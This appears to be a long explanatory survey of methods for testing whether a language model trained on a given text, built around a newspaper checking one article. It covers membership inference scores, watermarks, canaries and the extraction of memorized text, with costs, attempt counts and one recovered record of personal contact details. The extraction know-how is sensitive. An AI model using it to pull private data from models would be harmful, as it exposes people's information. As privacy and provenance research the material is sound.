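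No outsider can run LiRA on a commercial model, because that would require training dozens of models of the same kind on similar data. LiRA is useful because it shows how much evidence of membership there is to find.

### How much trace one pass leaves

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for this purpose, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. Most of the tests used 128 reference models, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

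Under ordinary conditions, with one pass over the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC was below 0.7 at every model size. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in it.

Training leaves only a weak trace of any single text. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss on a batch of texts. For the 140-million-parameter model, a batch had 128 texts and one pass through the training data took more than 50,000 steps. A single text therefore contributed 1/128 of one small adjustment, and later steps could undo its effect. The model would also have learned much of the same content from similar texts, which lowers the loss on non-members too.

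Commercial training sets make each text's share smaller still. In a set of 15 trillion tokens, the *Courier*'s 800 tokens would be about one part in 19 billion. Shi and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that there is a limit to how much one text can change a model's outputs. The limit rises with the number of times the text occurs and with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. It falls as the dataset grows.

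The experiments by Hayes and colleagues mostly fit this explanation. Texts from late in training were easier to identify than those from early on, which suggests that a text's effect on the model fades as training continues. Repetition made texts much easier to identify. For a 44-million-parameter model, one pass over a full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes over half of it gave 0.744 with the same total amount of training. With a 140-million-parameter model and only 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after 13.

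In single-pass training of the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with a dataset of about a million texts, a seventh of the usual number for a model of that size. It was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets.

Results for individual texts were unstable as well. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on different random halves of about 17 million texts and treated each model in turn as the target. The estimated probability of recognizing a member averaged 54%, and for a typical text it varied by about 14 percentage points between models. LiRA could therefore easily flag a text as a member for one model and as a non-member for another with the same design. Longer texts and texts with unusual words were easier to recognize.

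Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the model could reproduce the texts that LiRA recognized. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 top-scoring texts and measured the probability of the next 50. They could not extract any of the 713 texts that were in the training data with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between success at membership inference and at extraction, so a high membership score does not indicate that the model will output the text.

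It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, larger models were easier to attack, but commercial developers also use far more data. For a text that occurs once, any test will probably still be weak, because LiRA did only moderately well even with advantages that no outside tester has.

### Scores from text alone

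With text-only access, estimating every token's probability precisely takes too many samples, so several methods make do with rougher estimates.

SaMIA gives the model the first half of a text, asks for several continuations, and measures how many word sequences from the real second half appear in them. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, identify a weakness in this method. Each continuation soon departs from the original text, and the model then builds on its own words instead of the original ones.

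Their own method, SimMIA, samples one word at a time, always giving the model the true text up to that point. It measures how close each sampled word is in meaning to the real next word by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. Closeness runs from 0 to 1, and *s* is the average closeness at one position. SimMIA divides *s* with a prefix of known non-members by *s* without it, then averages these ratios over the text. As in ReCaLL, the prefix should lower *s* more for members, so a low average suggests membership. On 32-word texts and Pythia-6.9B, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.70. That fell to 0.56 when Yi and Li generated whole continuations instead of single words, and to 0.57 when they left out the prefix.

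WPMIA, by Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, is closer to the log-probability scores:

1. **Sampling words.** For each word in the text, the tester gives the model everything before it and asks for the next word, 10 or 100 times.
2. **Smoothing.** A sampled word that matches the real one counts as 1. Any other word counts as exp((*c* − 1)/τ), where *c* is the similarity of the two words' embeddings and τ is a constant, set to 0.1 for the commercial models. The average count is the estimated probability of the real word.
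3. **Combining.** The tester takes the logarithm of each estimate and averages over the text. This gives an estimated log-likelihood, *LL*₀.
4. **Contrasting prefixes.** The tester repeats the whole process with seven known non-members before the text, which gives *LL*ₙ, and again with seven known members, which gives *LL*ₘ. The final score is (*LL*ₙ − *LL*ₘ)/*LL*₀, and members should score higher.

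Smoothing deals with words that never appear in the samples. Suppose the real word is "cracked", and of ten sampled words, four are "broken", which has a similarity of 0.7 to "cracked", and six are unrelated. Plain counting gives "cracked" a probability of zero. With smoothing, each "broken" counts as exp(−3), or about 0.05, so the estimate is 0.02. This is more useful than zero, but it is no longer strictly an estimate of how often the model would write "cracked", because it would be above zero even for a model that always wrote "broken".

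As an example with invented values, if *LL*₀ is −3.0, *LL*ₙ is −3.3 and *LL*ₘ is −2.8, the score is 0.17. If the prefixes make less difference, and *LL*ₙ is −3.0 and *LL*ₘ is −2.9 with the same *LL*₀, the score is 0.03.

Niu and colleagues tested all three methods on three commercial models, with 32-word texts from 120 members and 120 non-members, except for a few that they used as prefixes. They took 10 samples per word for SimMIA and WPMIA. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

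| Model | SaMIA | SimMIA | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.66, 13.3% | 0.83, 37.2% | 0.91, 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57, 15.0% | 0.74, 28.5% | 0.78, 36.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.63, 8.0% | 0.61, 6.2% | 0.66, 22.1% |

WPMIA's TPR averaged 42% but varied threefold between models. The sample was so small that an FPR of 5% meant about six false alarms. A few unusual non-members could therefore move the threshold and change the TPR considerably. On GPT-5-Chat, a version of SimMIA that only counts exact matches reached 73.3%, better than WPMIA.

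An AUC of 0.91 from 10 samples per word is surprisingly high, given that LiRA stayed below 0.7 with 128 reference models. This may be partly because the members were Wikipedia articles, which have many copies on the web and so may occur many times in a training set. The members also described events from 2015 and 2016, while the non-members described events from 2025, so the test may have been partly detecting dates.

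Most of WPMIA's power comes from its prefixes. On Pythia-6.9B with 32-word texts, the AUC was 0.59 without prefixes, 0.75 with the non-member prefix, and 0.85 when the member prefix was added. It fell to 0.57 when Niu and colleagues used correctly labelled prefixes from GitHub instead of Wikipedia, and to 0.49 when they gave six of the 14 prefix texts the wrong label. Prefixes written by language models gave 0.75. A tester therefore needs prefixes that resemble the text under test and has to label most of them correctly as members or non-members, which is hard with a closed model.

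The results have not been easy to reproduce either. Yi and Li reported an AUC of 0.87 for SimMIA on Claude 4.5 Haiku, but Niu and colleagues got 0.61 with the same method, model and benchmark. Both teams drew 240 texts and took 10 samples per word, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance in which texts they drew. On GPT-5-Chat, Niu and colleagues got the higher AUC, 0.83 compared with Yi and Li's 0.76. Until someone explains these differences, a single published figure is not enough to judge how far to trust a test of this kind.

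Running WPMIA took about 240,000 requests per model and cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude and $78 for Gemini. The GPT-5-Chat figure is about a dollar per 32-word text, so scoring the *Courier*'s article in 19 such pieces would cost about $20. Taking 100 samples per word instead of 10 raised the AUC on Pythia-6.9B from 0.68 to 0.84, but would require ten times as many requests.

Log probabilities help a great deal when a model returns them. When Yi and Li ran SimMIA on GPT-4.1-mini, using log probabilities raised the AUC from 0.85 with text alone to 0.94.

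### Quizzes about the text

Other text-only methods test recall by asking questions. Chang and colleagues introduced the name cloze in 2023. The tester takes a passage from a book, removes a character's name, and asks the model to fill it in. The passage contains no other names, so a reader who doesn't know the book can rarely guess the answer. Shi and colleagues relied on this work for the 50 books they counted as members in their GPT-3 test.

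In DE-COP, which Duarte and colleagues introduced in 2024, the tester shows the model a passage with three paraphrases of it and asks which is the original. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a success rate well above that over many passages suggests the text was in the training data. A model might also choose the original because the paraphrases read less naturally, which the tester can check by giving the same quiz on books published after the model's training ended.

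*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on a text's content instead of its wording. GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions about each text, and the text is classed as training data if the target model gets at least two right. The AUC averaged 0.873 over six models and was 0.95 for GPT-4o. The method needs four requests per text, compared with about 1,000 for WPMIA on a 32-word text. Simple questions worked better than complicated ones, and questions about words worked better than questions about numbers.

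However, these figures don't apply to ordinary training data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the member texts, using small datasets, which leaves a much stronger trace than one pass over a huge collection. The rule for deciding membership is also lenient. If each question has four options, random guessing will get at least two of the four questions right 26% of the time. A model trained on other texts about the subject will do better than that, even if this text wasn't in its training data.

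## Proving that a text was in the training data

Suppose the *Courier*'s editor runs WPMIA on the bridge article and gets a higher score than 95% of known non-members. The editor may well suspect that the developer trained on the article, but a judge would want to know how often the test gives such a score to an article the developer never used. Zhang and colleagues argue that no outsider can answer this for an ordinary text, so no membership score is proof.

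### The comparison an outsider cannot make

The judge needs to know how often the bridge article would still get a high score if the chatbot had been trained on everything except that article. Measuring this false positive rate would require training the chatbot that way many times. Researchers can do this with small models, as LiRA requires, but an outsider testing a commercial chatbot has neither the training data nor the details of the training procedure.

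The editor could easily measure a different rate by scoring a few hundred other articles that the model cannot have seen and counting the high scores, but this varies the article and keeps the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues show with an artificial example how much the two rates can differ. Suppose a model trained without the bridge article is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, depending on luck in training, while its loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag the bridge article half the time, but a check on the other articles will give a false positive rate of zero.

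This problem goes away if the article under test is drawn at random from the same pool as the comparison articles, because the draw is unlikely to pick the one article on which the model behaves oddly. Researchers have tried to build such a pool from later texts, texts close to the training cutoff, and unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues reject all three approaches.

### Later texts and blind classifiers

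Many evaluations of membership tests use texts written after the model's training cutoff as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked how easily such texts can be told from the members without querying any model. In WikiMIA, the Wikipedia test set that Shi and colleagues built, the members describe events from before 2017 and the non-members events from 2023 onwards. Labelling a text a member if it mentions no date after 2022 gives a TPR of 52% at an FPR of 5%, compared with 43% for Min-K%++, the best published attack at the time. A classifier that learned which words are more common in each group reached 95% on texts not used to train it.

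Das and colleagues found the same problem in all eight test sets they examined, including these five:

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
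| arXiv papers, one month before the cutoff against one month after | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The BookMIA row includes the AUC of 0.88 that Shi and colleagues reported for Min-K% on GPT-3. An attack may still detect some real trace of training when tested on these sets, but the results aren't evidence of this, because a method with no access to the model does better.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested Min-K% more directly by replacing WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia passages that the developers of the Pythia models had held back from training. Neither group then contained any members, but Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of 0.7. When members and non-members came from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

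The eight sets do not include the Wikipedia texts on which Niu and colleagues tested GPT-5-Chat. Running a blind classifier on those texts would show how much of the 0.91 AUC could be explained by dates alone.

### Texts near the cutoff, and unpublished drafts

Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff removes most of the difference in dates. The last row of the table reflects this, with a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, which is not much better than guessing. Some difference remains even over one month. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a computer vision conference. Conformal tests, which turn a text's rank among comparable non-members into an error rate, also depend on how well those non-members match the text.

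The main limitation is that the method works only for texts published near the cutoff. The *Courier* could use it on the bridge article only if the model's training data ended around the end of March. Zhang and colleagues point out that even then, the developer may have crawled the newspaper's website a year earlier, so that the archive is in the training data but the tested articles are not. The official cutoff may also be inaccurate. And an article published just before the cutoff will have had little time to spread to other sites, so any trace of it will be weak.

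Maini and colleagues suggested using drafts as an alternative. An author could show that the model assigns a lower loss to the published text than to drafts nobody else has seen. But the published text is usually more polished than its drafts, and may have a lower loss for that reason.

A more serious objection, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and none of the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. To calculate the false positive rate, someone would have to work out what the whole web would look like if the other name had come up, and train a model on that.

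The objection is weaker for a local news report than for a famous novel, but it still applies. If a television station's website repeated the *Courier*'s phrase "14 cracked bolts", a model trained on that website would favour the *Courier*'s wording too. The test cannot distinguish this from training on the article itself, and whether it counts as using the article is a legal question.

An accused developer could also attack the test by producing lookalikes. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests on image classifiers often flag non-members that resemble a member. They describe a trial in which an investigator presents a list of flagged images, and the developer responds with new images of the same kind that the test also flags. The false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the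 whole dataset. In forensic firearm matching, the measured false positive rate similarly rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when studies stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the candidates. Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership tests can help direct an investigation but should not be the only evidence that a particular item was in the training data.

### A statistical correction

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to correct for differences between members and non-members without retraining the model. It treats training on a text like a medical treatment and estimates how much that training changes the text's score. Comparing old members with new non-members is like comparing patients who chose a drug with patients who didn't. The two groups may differ for other reasons, but a researcher can adjust for the visible differences.

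The adjustment uses a classifier that estimates, from the text alone, the probability π that a text is a member. Each non-member then gets a weight of π/(1 − π), so one that looks 80% likely to be a member counts four times, and one that looks 20% likely counts as a quarter. The weighted non-members resemble the members much more closely, so a remaining difference in scores is better evidence of an effect of training.

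In one experiment, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. When the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, the model's loss separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.95. The correction lowered this to about 0.6, close to the result when the non-members were Biden titles left out of fine-tuning. The correction also removed most of the apparent signal for arXiv papers and GitHub code from the training data of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

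The correction needs known members and known non-members, and every kind of member must have a counterpart among the non-members. If only the members mention events from 2016, no weighting can correct for that difference. More importantly, the correction estimates averages over many texts. Even and colleagues state that the effect of training on a single text cannot be identified, because nobody observes the same model both with and without that text in its training data. Their method can therefore show whether a test works on a collection, but it doesn't give the *Courier* an error rate for the bridge article.

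### When members are rare

Even a test with known error rates can produce mostly false accusations, as in the earlier example of an archive of 10,000 articles. On the commercial models, WPMIA had an average TPR of 42% at an FPR of 5%. If these figures are exactly right, a flagged article has about a 48% chance of being a member when one candidate in ten is a member, and about an 8% chance when one in a hundred is.

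A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the TPR divided by the FPR, which is 8.4 here. To raise the probability of membership from 1% to 95%, a test would have to multiply the odds by about 1,900, which at the same TPR requires an FPR of about 0.02%. To establish an FPR that low, the editor would need more than 13,000 suitable non-members with no false alarms, and Niu and colleagues used 120. Other evidence may be easier to get. If server records showed that the developer's crawler had visited the *Courier*'s site, and this put the probability of membership at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 89%.

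Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found a similar effect in models for images and shopping records. When at most 10% of the candidates were members and the attacker had to set the threshold without using the target model's own data, the share of items LiRA flagged as members that really were members often fell far below its earlier level of nearly 100%. The items it flagged at very low FPRs also changed considerably from one training run to the next.

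### Random canaries

A data owner who plans ahead can avoid the problem of the missing comparison. The owner draws a meaningless string at random, called a canary, and publishes it with the text. If a model later assigns the canary a higher probability than the strings the owner could have drawn instead, either the model was trained on the canary or the result is due to chance, and the probability of such a chance result is easy to calculate.

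Let *X* be the set of possible strings and |*X*| the number of strings in it. The tester ranks them all by the model's loss, lowest first, and accuses the developer if the published string *x* is among the first *k*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the FPR is at most *k*/|*X*|:

1. Assume the developer did not train on *x*, and that nothing else in the training data depended on which string the owner drew.
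2. Take any model that could result from this training. Its losses on the strings are fixed, so at most *k* strings can be in the first *k* places.
3. Since the draw had no influence on the model, *x* is equally likely to be any of the |*X*| strings. The chance that it is one of those *k* is at most *k*/|*X*|.
4. This holds for every possible model, so it also holds on average over all the models that training could have produced.

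A text's owner can bound the false positive rate (FPR) without retraining the model, because the bound comes from the owner's random choice of identifier. A random nine-digit identifier in a newspaper article, for example, has a billion possible values. If the newspaper accuses the developer only when the identifier ranks first among them, the FPR is at most one in a billion. If it accuses when the identifier ranks in the top ten million, the FPR is at most 1%.

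Scoring a billion identifiers would be slow and expensive, so a tester would more likely draw 9,999 alternatives at random and rank the real one among them. If the real identifier was not in the training data, all 10,000 are random draws and each is equally likely to come first. Ranking first therefore supports a false positive rate of one in 10,000, but no lower. An identifier that ranked 50,000th among the full billion would still come first in the sample about 61% of the time.

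That is still far better than a membership score. If the test detected half of the texts that were in the training data, first place would multiply the odds of membership by 5,000, raising a 1% chance to 98%.

Detecting the canary is harder than bounding the error. A string that occurs once in a huge training set leaves as little trace as any other text. The owner can repeat the same string on many pages, but developers often remove repeated material. The owner can instead give each article its own identifier and combine the ranks. If the identifiers rank on average 47% of the way down their lists, where chance would give 50%, the AUC is only 0.53. But over 1,000 articles, chance would produce an average that low only about once in 2,000 tests. Such a result would show that the developer had used some of the articles, but not which ones.

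The ranking requires log probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and the main commercial interfaces no longer return these. With text-only access, the tester can give the model the article up to the identifier and ask it to continue. If 1,000 attempts produce 1,000 nine-digit numbers, the chance that one matches by luck is at most one in a million. However, this test works only if the model has memorized the identifier well enough to write it out.

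The owner must also be able to show afterwards that the draw was random, for instance by depositing a record of it before publication. The string should be where crawlers will collect it but readers won't quote it, such as in hidden text in the page's code, and it must survive the developer's data cleaning. This doesn't help with an article the developer has already collected.

### Watermarked datasets

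A watermark spreads the random signal through the text. The owner picks a random secret key, rewrites the dataset so that certain word choices become slightly more common, and later checks whether the same choices are also more common in a model's output.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, designed a watermark that a tester can detect from generated text alone:

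1. The owner lists fairly common words in the dataset and randomly selects 250 pairs of them as the key.
2. A language model makes small edits so that the two words of each pair appear together more often, without changing the meaning.
3. After release, the tester asks the suspect model for thousands of new texts of the same general kind.
4. For every possible pair, the tester measures how much more the two words occur together in the output than in the original dataset, and marks the pairs above a threshold.
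5. The tester counts how many of the key's pairs are marked and calculates how often a random key would do as well. This probability is the p-value.

Suppose 2% of all possible pairs are marked. A random key of 250 pairs would contain about five of them. If the real key contains 14, the p-value is about 0.0006. As with canaries, the guarantee comes from the random draw, so it holds for any model whose output is independent of the key.

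Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on watermarked versions of three benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions. At a 5% significance level, they detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. They used 20,000 outputs per test, although 5,000 were enough for the one model on which they varied the number. They could still typically detect the watermark in all four models when watermarked text made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, but only in the two larger models when it made up 0.7%. Watermarking barely changed the difficulty of the benchmarks, moving the models' accuracy by about half a percentage point on average.

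*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a watermark that can also be detected from generated text alone. The owner has a language model rephrase the whole dataset while a private key influences its choice of words. The tester then uses the same key to score the suspect model's output, but only at positions where many different words were plausible, because the watermark has most effect there. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the p-values ranged from 0.05 down to 10⁻¹⁷². In Huang and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice benchmarks, however, TRACE succeeded in only 36 of 60 runs. *Leave No Trace* also reports a weaker signal on such benchmarks.

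Both teams tested models whose developers had made two or three passes over the watermarked data late in training. That is a realistic way to misuse a benchmark or a specialist dataset. A newspaper is more likely to worry about a single pass during pre-training, and Huang and colleagues leave that case open. To watermark its articles, the newspaper would also have to let a language model edit them before publication.

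### Tests based on order

Some datasets already contain a random choice that a tester can use. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) turns this into a test. The simplest version compares the log probability of the file in its published order with that of *m* random shuffles. If *b* shuffles are more probable than the original, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), so the smallest p-value that 99 shuffles can give is 0.01.

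To get smaller p-values without billions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the file into 50 blocks. In each block they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens with benchmarks deliberately mixed in. All seven benchmarks that occurred at least ten times gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The three that occurred once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which are not evidence that the model was trained on them. Detection became reliable at about four copies.

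The guarantee fails if the published order was never random. At least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a widely used benchmark, seem to have this problem, because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across languages, applied the test to several open models and flagged nearly all of them for several benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If a file keeps those questions together, the original order may be easier for any model to predict. But the base version of Gemma was not flagged, so this may not explain all the results.

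Benchmark creators can prevent the problem by shuffling the questions before release and announcing that they did. The test still requires log probabilities for the prompt, and it won't work if a developer reshuffles the questions before training.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another, using the random order in which the original developer fed texts to its model. Models retain late texts slightly better than early ones, so if a suspect model's log probabilities rise with a text's position in a developer's training run, the suspect probably derives from that developer's model. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test requires the original developer's ordered training record, so it can help a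 developer whose model someone has copied, but not a newspaper trying to find out whether a developer used its articles.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests a whole collection by combining many weak membership scores. Maini and colleagues start with suspect texts, which the developer may have used, and private texts of exactly the same kind, which it cannot have used. They divide each group in half. They compute 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves and fit a linear model to find which scores separate the groups. They then apply this model to the second halves and test whether the suspect texts score differently from the private ones on average.

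On Pythia's training data, the method worked for all 20 types of text with 1,000 examples of each, and for more than half of them with about 100. It gave no false positives when neither group was in the training data. The p-value threshold of 0.1 is strict because of how the method combines ten repeated tests. Even if each test gives 0.01, the combined p-value is 0.096, just under the threshold.

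The method was less reliable in TRACE's tests on fine-tuned models. It reached a p-value below 0.05 in 7 of 12 cases, although the models had been trained on the data for three passes. It also needs the model's loss on each text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that compares the suspect model with reference models instead. Its harder test cases are models trained on different texts from the same source as the texts in question, which might well be true of an innocent developer's model.

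The main difficulty is obtaining private texts that don't differ systematically from the suspect texts. Any such difference will produce a small p-value whether or not the developer used the suspect texts, and adding more texts will only make the wrong answer look more certain. The *Courier*'s rejected articles would be unsuitable because the editors' reasons for rejecting them probably reflect differences from the published ones.

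A newspaper could make its future articles testable by writing two equally good versions of a paragraph in each one and tossing a coin to decide which to publish. A model that has learned nothing from the published versions should favour them about half the time, and the probability that it would favour 560 or more out of 1,000 is below one in 10,000. Such a result would show that the newspaper's wording had reached the training data, though possibly through other sites that copied it. STAMP, a watermarking method that compares published rewordings with private ones, instead uses a standard test on the differences in the model's scores. Huang and colleagues found that this test's false positive rate could exceed the stated level on models that had not been trained on the text. Counting how often the model favours the published version avoids that risk, because the coin toss alone determines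 the odds for such models.

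## Getting a model to reproduce its training text

If the chatbot printed the whole bridge report when given its first sentence, the *Courier*'s editor would have little need for a membership score. Whether a tester gets such a copy depends on how much of the text they supply, how many times they try, and how closely the output has to match the original.

### The standard test

Researchers usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage, let it write 50 more with greedy decoding, and count the passage as extracted only if all 50 match the original. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, so the editor would send the first sentence or two of the report and check the next 38 words. AI companies also use this kind of test in the reports they publish with new models, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024).

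The test takes little compute, but a single wrong token can make it miss a passage that the model can reproduce. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, whose greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, so the output diverged and the test counted the passage as a failure. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

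The standard test suits models that continue a text. A chatbot usually replies to the text instead, so extracting training text from commercial products requires a different procedure.

### How many attempts it takes

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with *q*, the probability that one attempt produces the passage. Since each attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, *n* independent attempts produce the passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To reach a chosen probability *P*, the tester needs *n* = ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *q*) attempts, rounded up.

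If *q* is 0.01 and the tester wants a 95% chance of success, the tester needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.1, attempts, which rounds up to 299. If *q* is one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.162 (the Pythia example) | 4 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 693,000 | 3 million |

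At one attempt per second, three million attempts would take five weeks. Some passages that Cooper and colleagues classed as memorized have a probability of around 10⁻²¹. Extracting one of those by sampling would take nearly seven times the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts per second.

Hayes and colleagues applied the formula to measure how much the standard test misses. They used 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are in the Pythia models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.1% from the 12-billion-parameter one. With no limit on the number of attempts, the figures rose to 9.0% and 16.1%.

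The standard test can also overstate what a user is likely to see. The smaller model needed more than 169 sampled attempts per email before the share of emails almost certain to appear reached the greedy rate. The test can also rank two models incorrectly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but with sampling GPT-Neo reproduced more of the emails at every number of attempts.

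A passage that one tester is unlikely to extract may still appear in another user's output. If a million users each send the same opening and *q* is one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the passage. This matters most for private information such as phone numbers, because a single disclosure can cause harm.

The formula assumes independent attempts and a constant *q*. On a commercial service, a filter that recognizes the passage can reduce the effective *q* to zero even if the model has memorized it, and repeating the prompt won't help. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the formula to models that need not write from left to right, by multiplying the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

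### Copies with small differences

Exact matching misses copies that any reader would recognize. If the chatbot reproduces the bridge report but writes "fourteen" for "14", the standard test records a failure. Near-verbatim measures allow a few such differences, so they need a way to count them.

The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Suppose the model leaves out "the" when it reproduces "Inspectors closed the Tarn Street bridge over 14 cracked bolts". One insertion repairs the sentence, so the Levenshtein distance is 1. The Hamming distance is 8, because every word from the third position on is in the wrong place. The Levenshtein distance is the better measure of copying here.

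To get the probability of a near-verbatim copy, a tester must add up the probabilities of all the acceptable versions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two positions, far too many to check one by one. The tester could instead sample outputs and count the close matches, but reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

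Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a much cheaper method. Beam search is a way of generating text that follows several promising continuations at once. Their version works like this:

1. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of the passage and looks up the 40 most likely next tokens.
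2. The tester keeps the 20 most probable continuations, extends each with its own 40 most likely next tokens, and again keeps the best 20 of the results.
3. The tester repeats this until the continuations are 50 tokens long. At the last step the tester keeps all of them, up to 800.
4. The tester adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are within a Levenshtein distance of 5 from the original.

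The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other acceptable versions. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

The method works because nearly every token in a memorized passage must rank near the top of the model's predictions. If a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.87, and no more than three tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1. A search that keeps only the most probable continuations is therefore unlikely to discard such a passage.

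The open model Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, and the search found close versions with a combined probability of at least 71.6%. By the attempts formula, reaching a 95% chance of success takes 20 attempts for an exact copy and at most three for a close one.

The gain is large across whole collections too. Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, counting a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001:

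| Method | Exact match | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

In one test, 1,606 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* counted as extracted from Llama 2 70B only when small edits were allowed. For four-fifths of them, the model could never generate the exact text under the sampling settings used. The edits were often trivial. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of generating a version that differed from the original only by a space next to a dash.

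A tester with logprob access could in principle run a similar search on a closed model if the interface continues a text instead of replying to it. With 20 continuations at each of 50 positions, the search would take about 1,000 requests per passage.

### GPT-2, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion

In the best-known early extractions from language models, researchers generated a great deal of text without looking for any particular document, then worked out which parts came from the training data.

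In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training text from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They looked for outputs to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with a reference, such as the probability given by a second language model. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 of the 1,800 candidates they selected were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

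Some of the extracted text came from a single training document, but OpenAI had trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over the data, and a string can also occur many times within one document. This repetition may explain why the text could be extracted, even though LiRA found only faint traces after one pass.

Checking candidates by hand limited how much training text researchers could find. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated this step by building a searchable index of the training data. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences that were in its training data. Earlier attacks had probably extracted far more training text than researchers could verify by hand.

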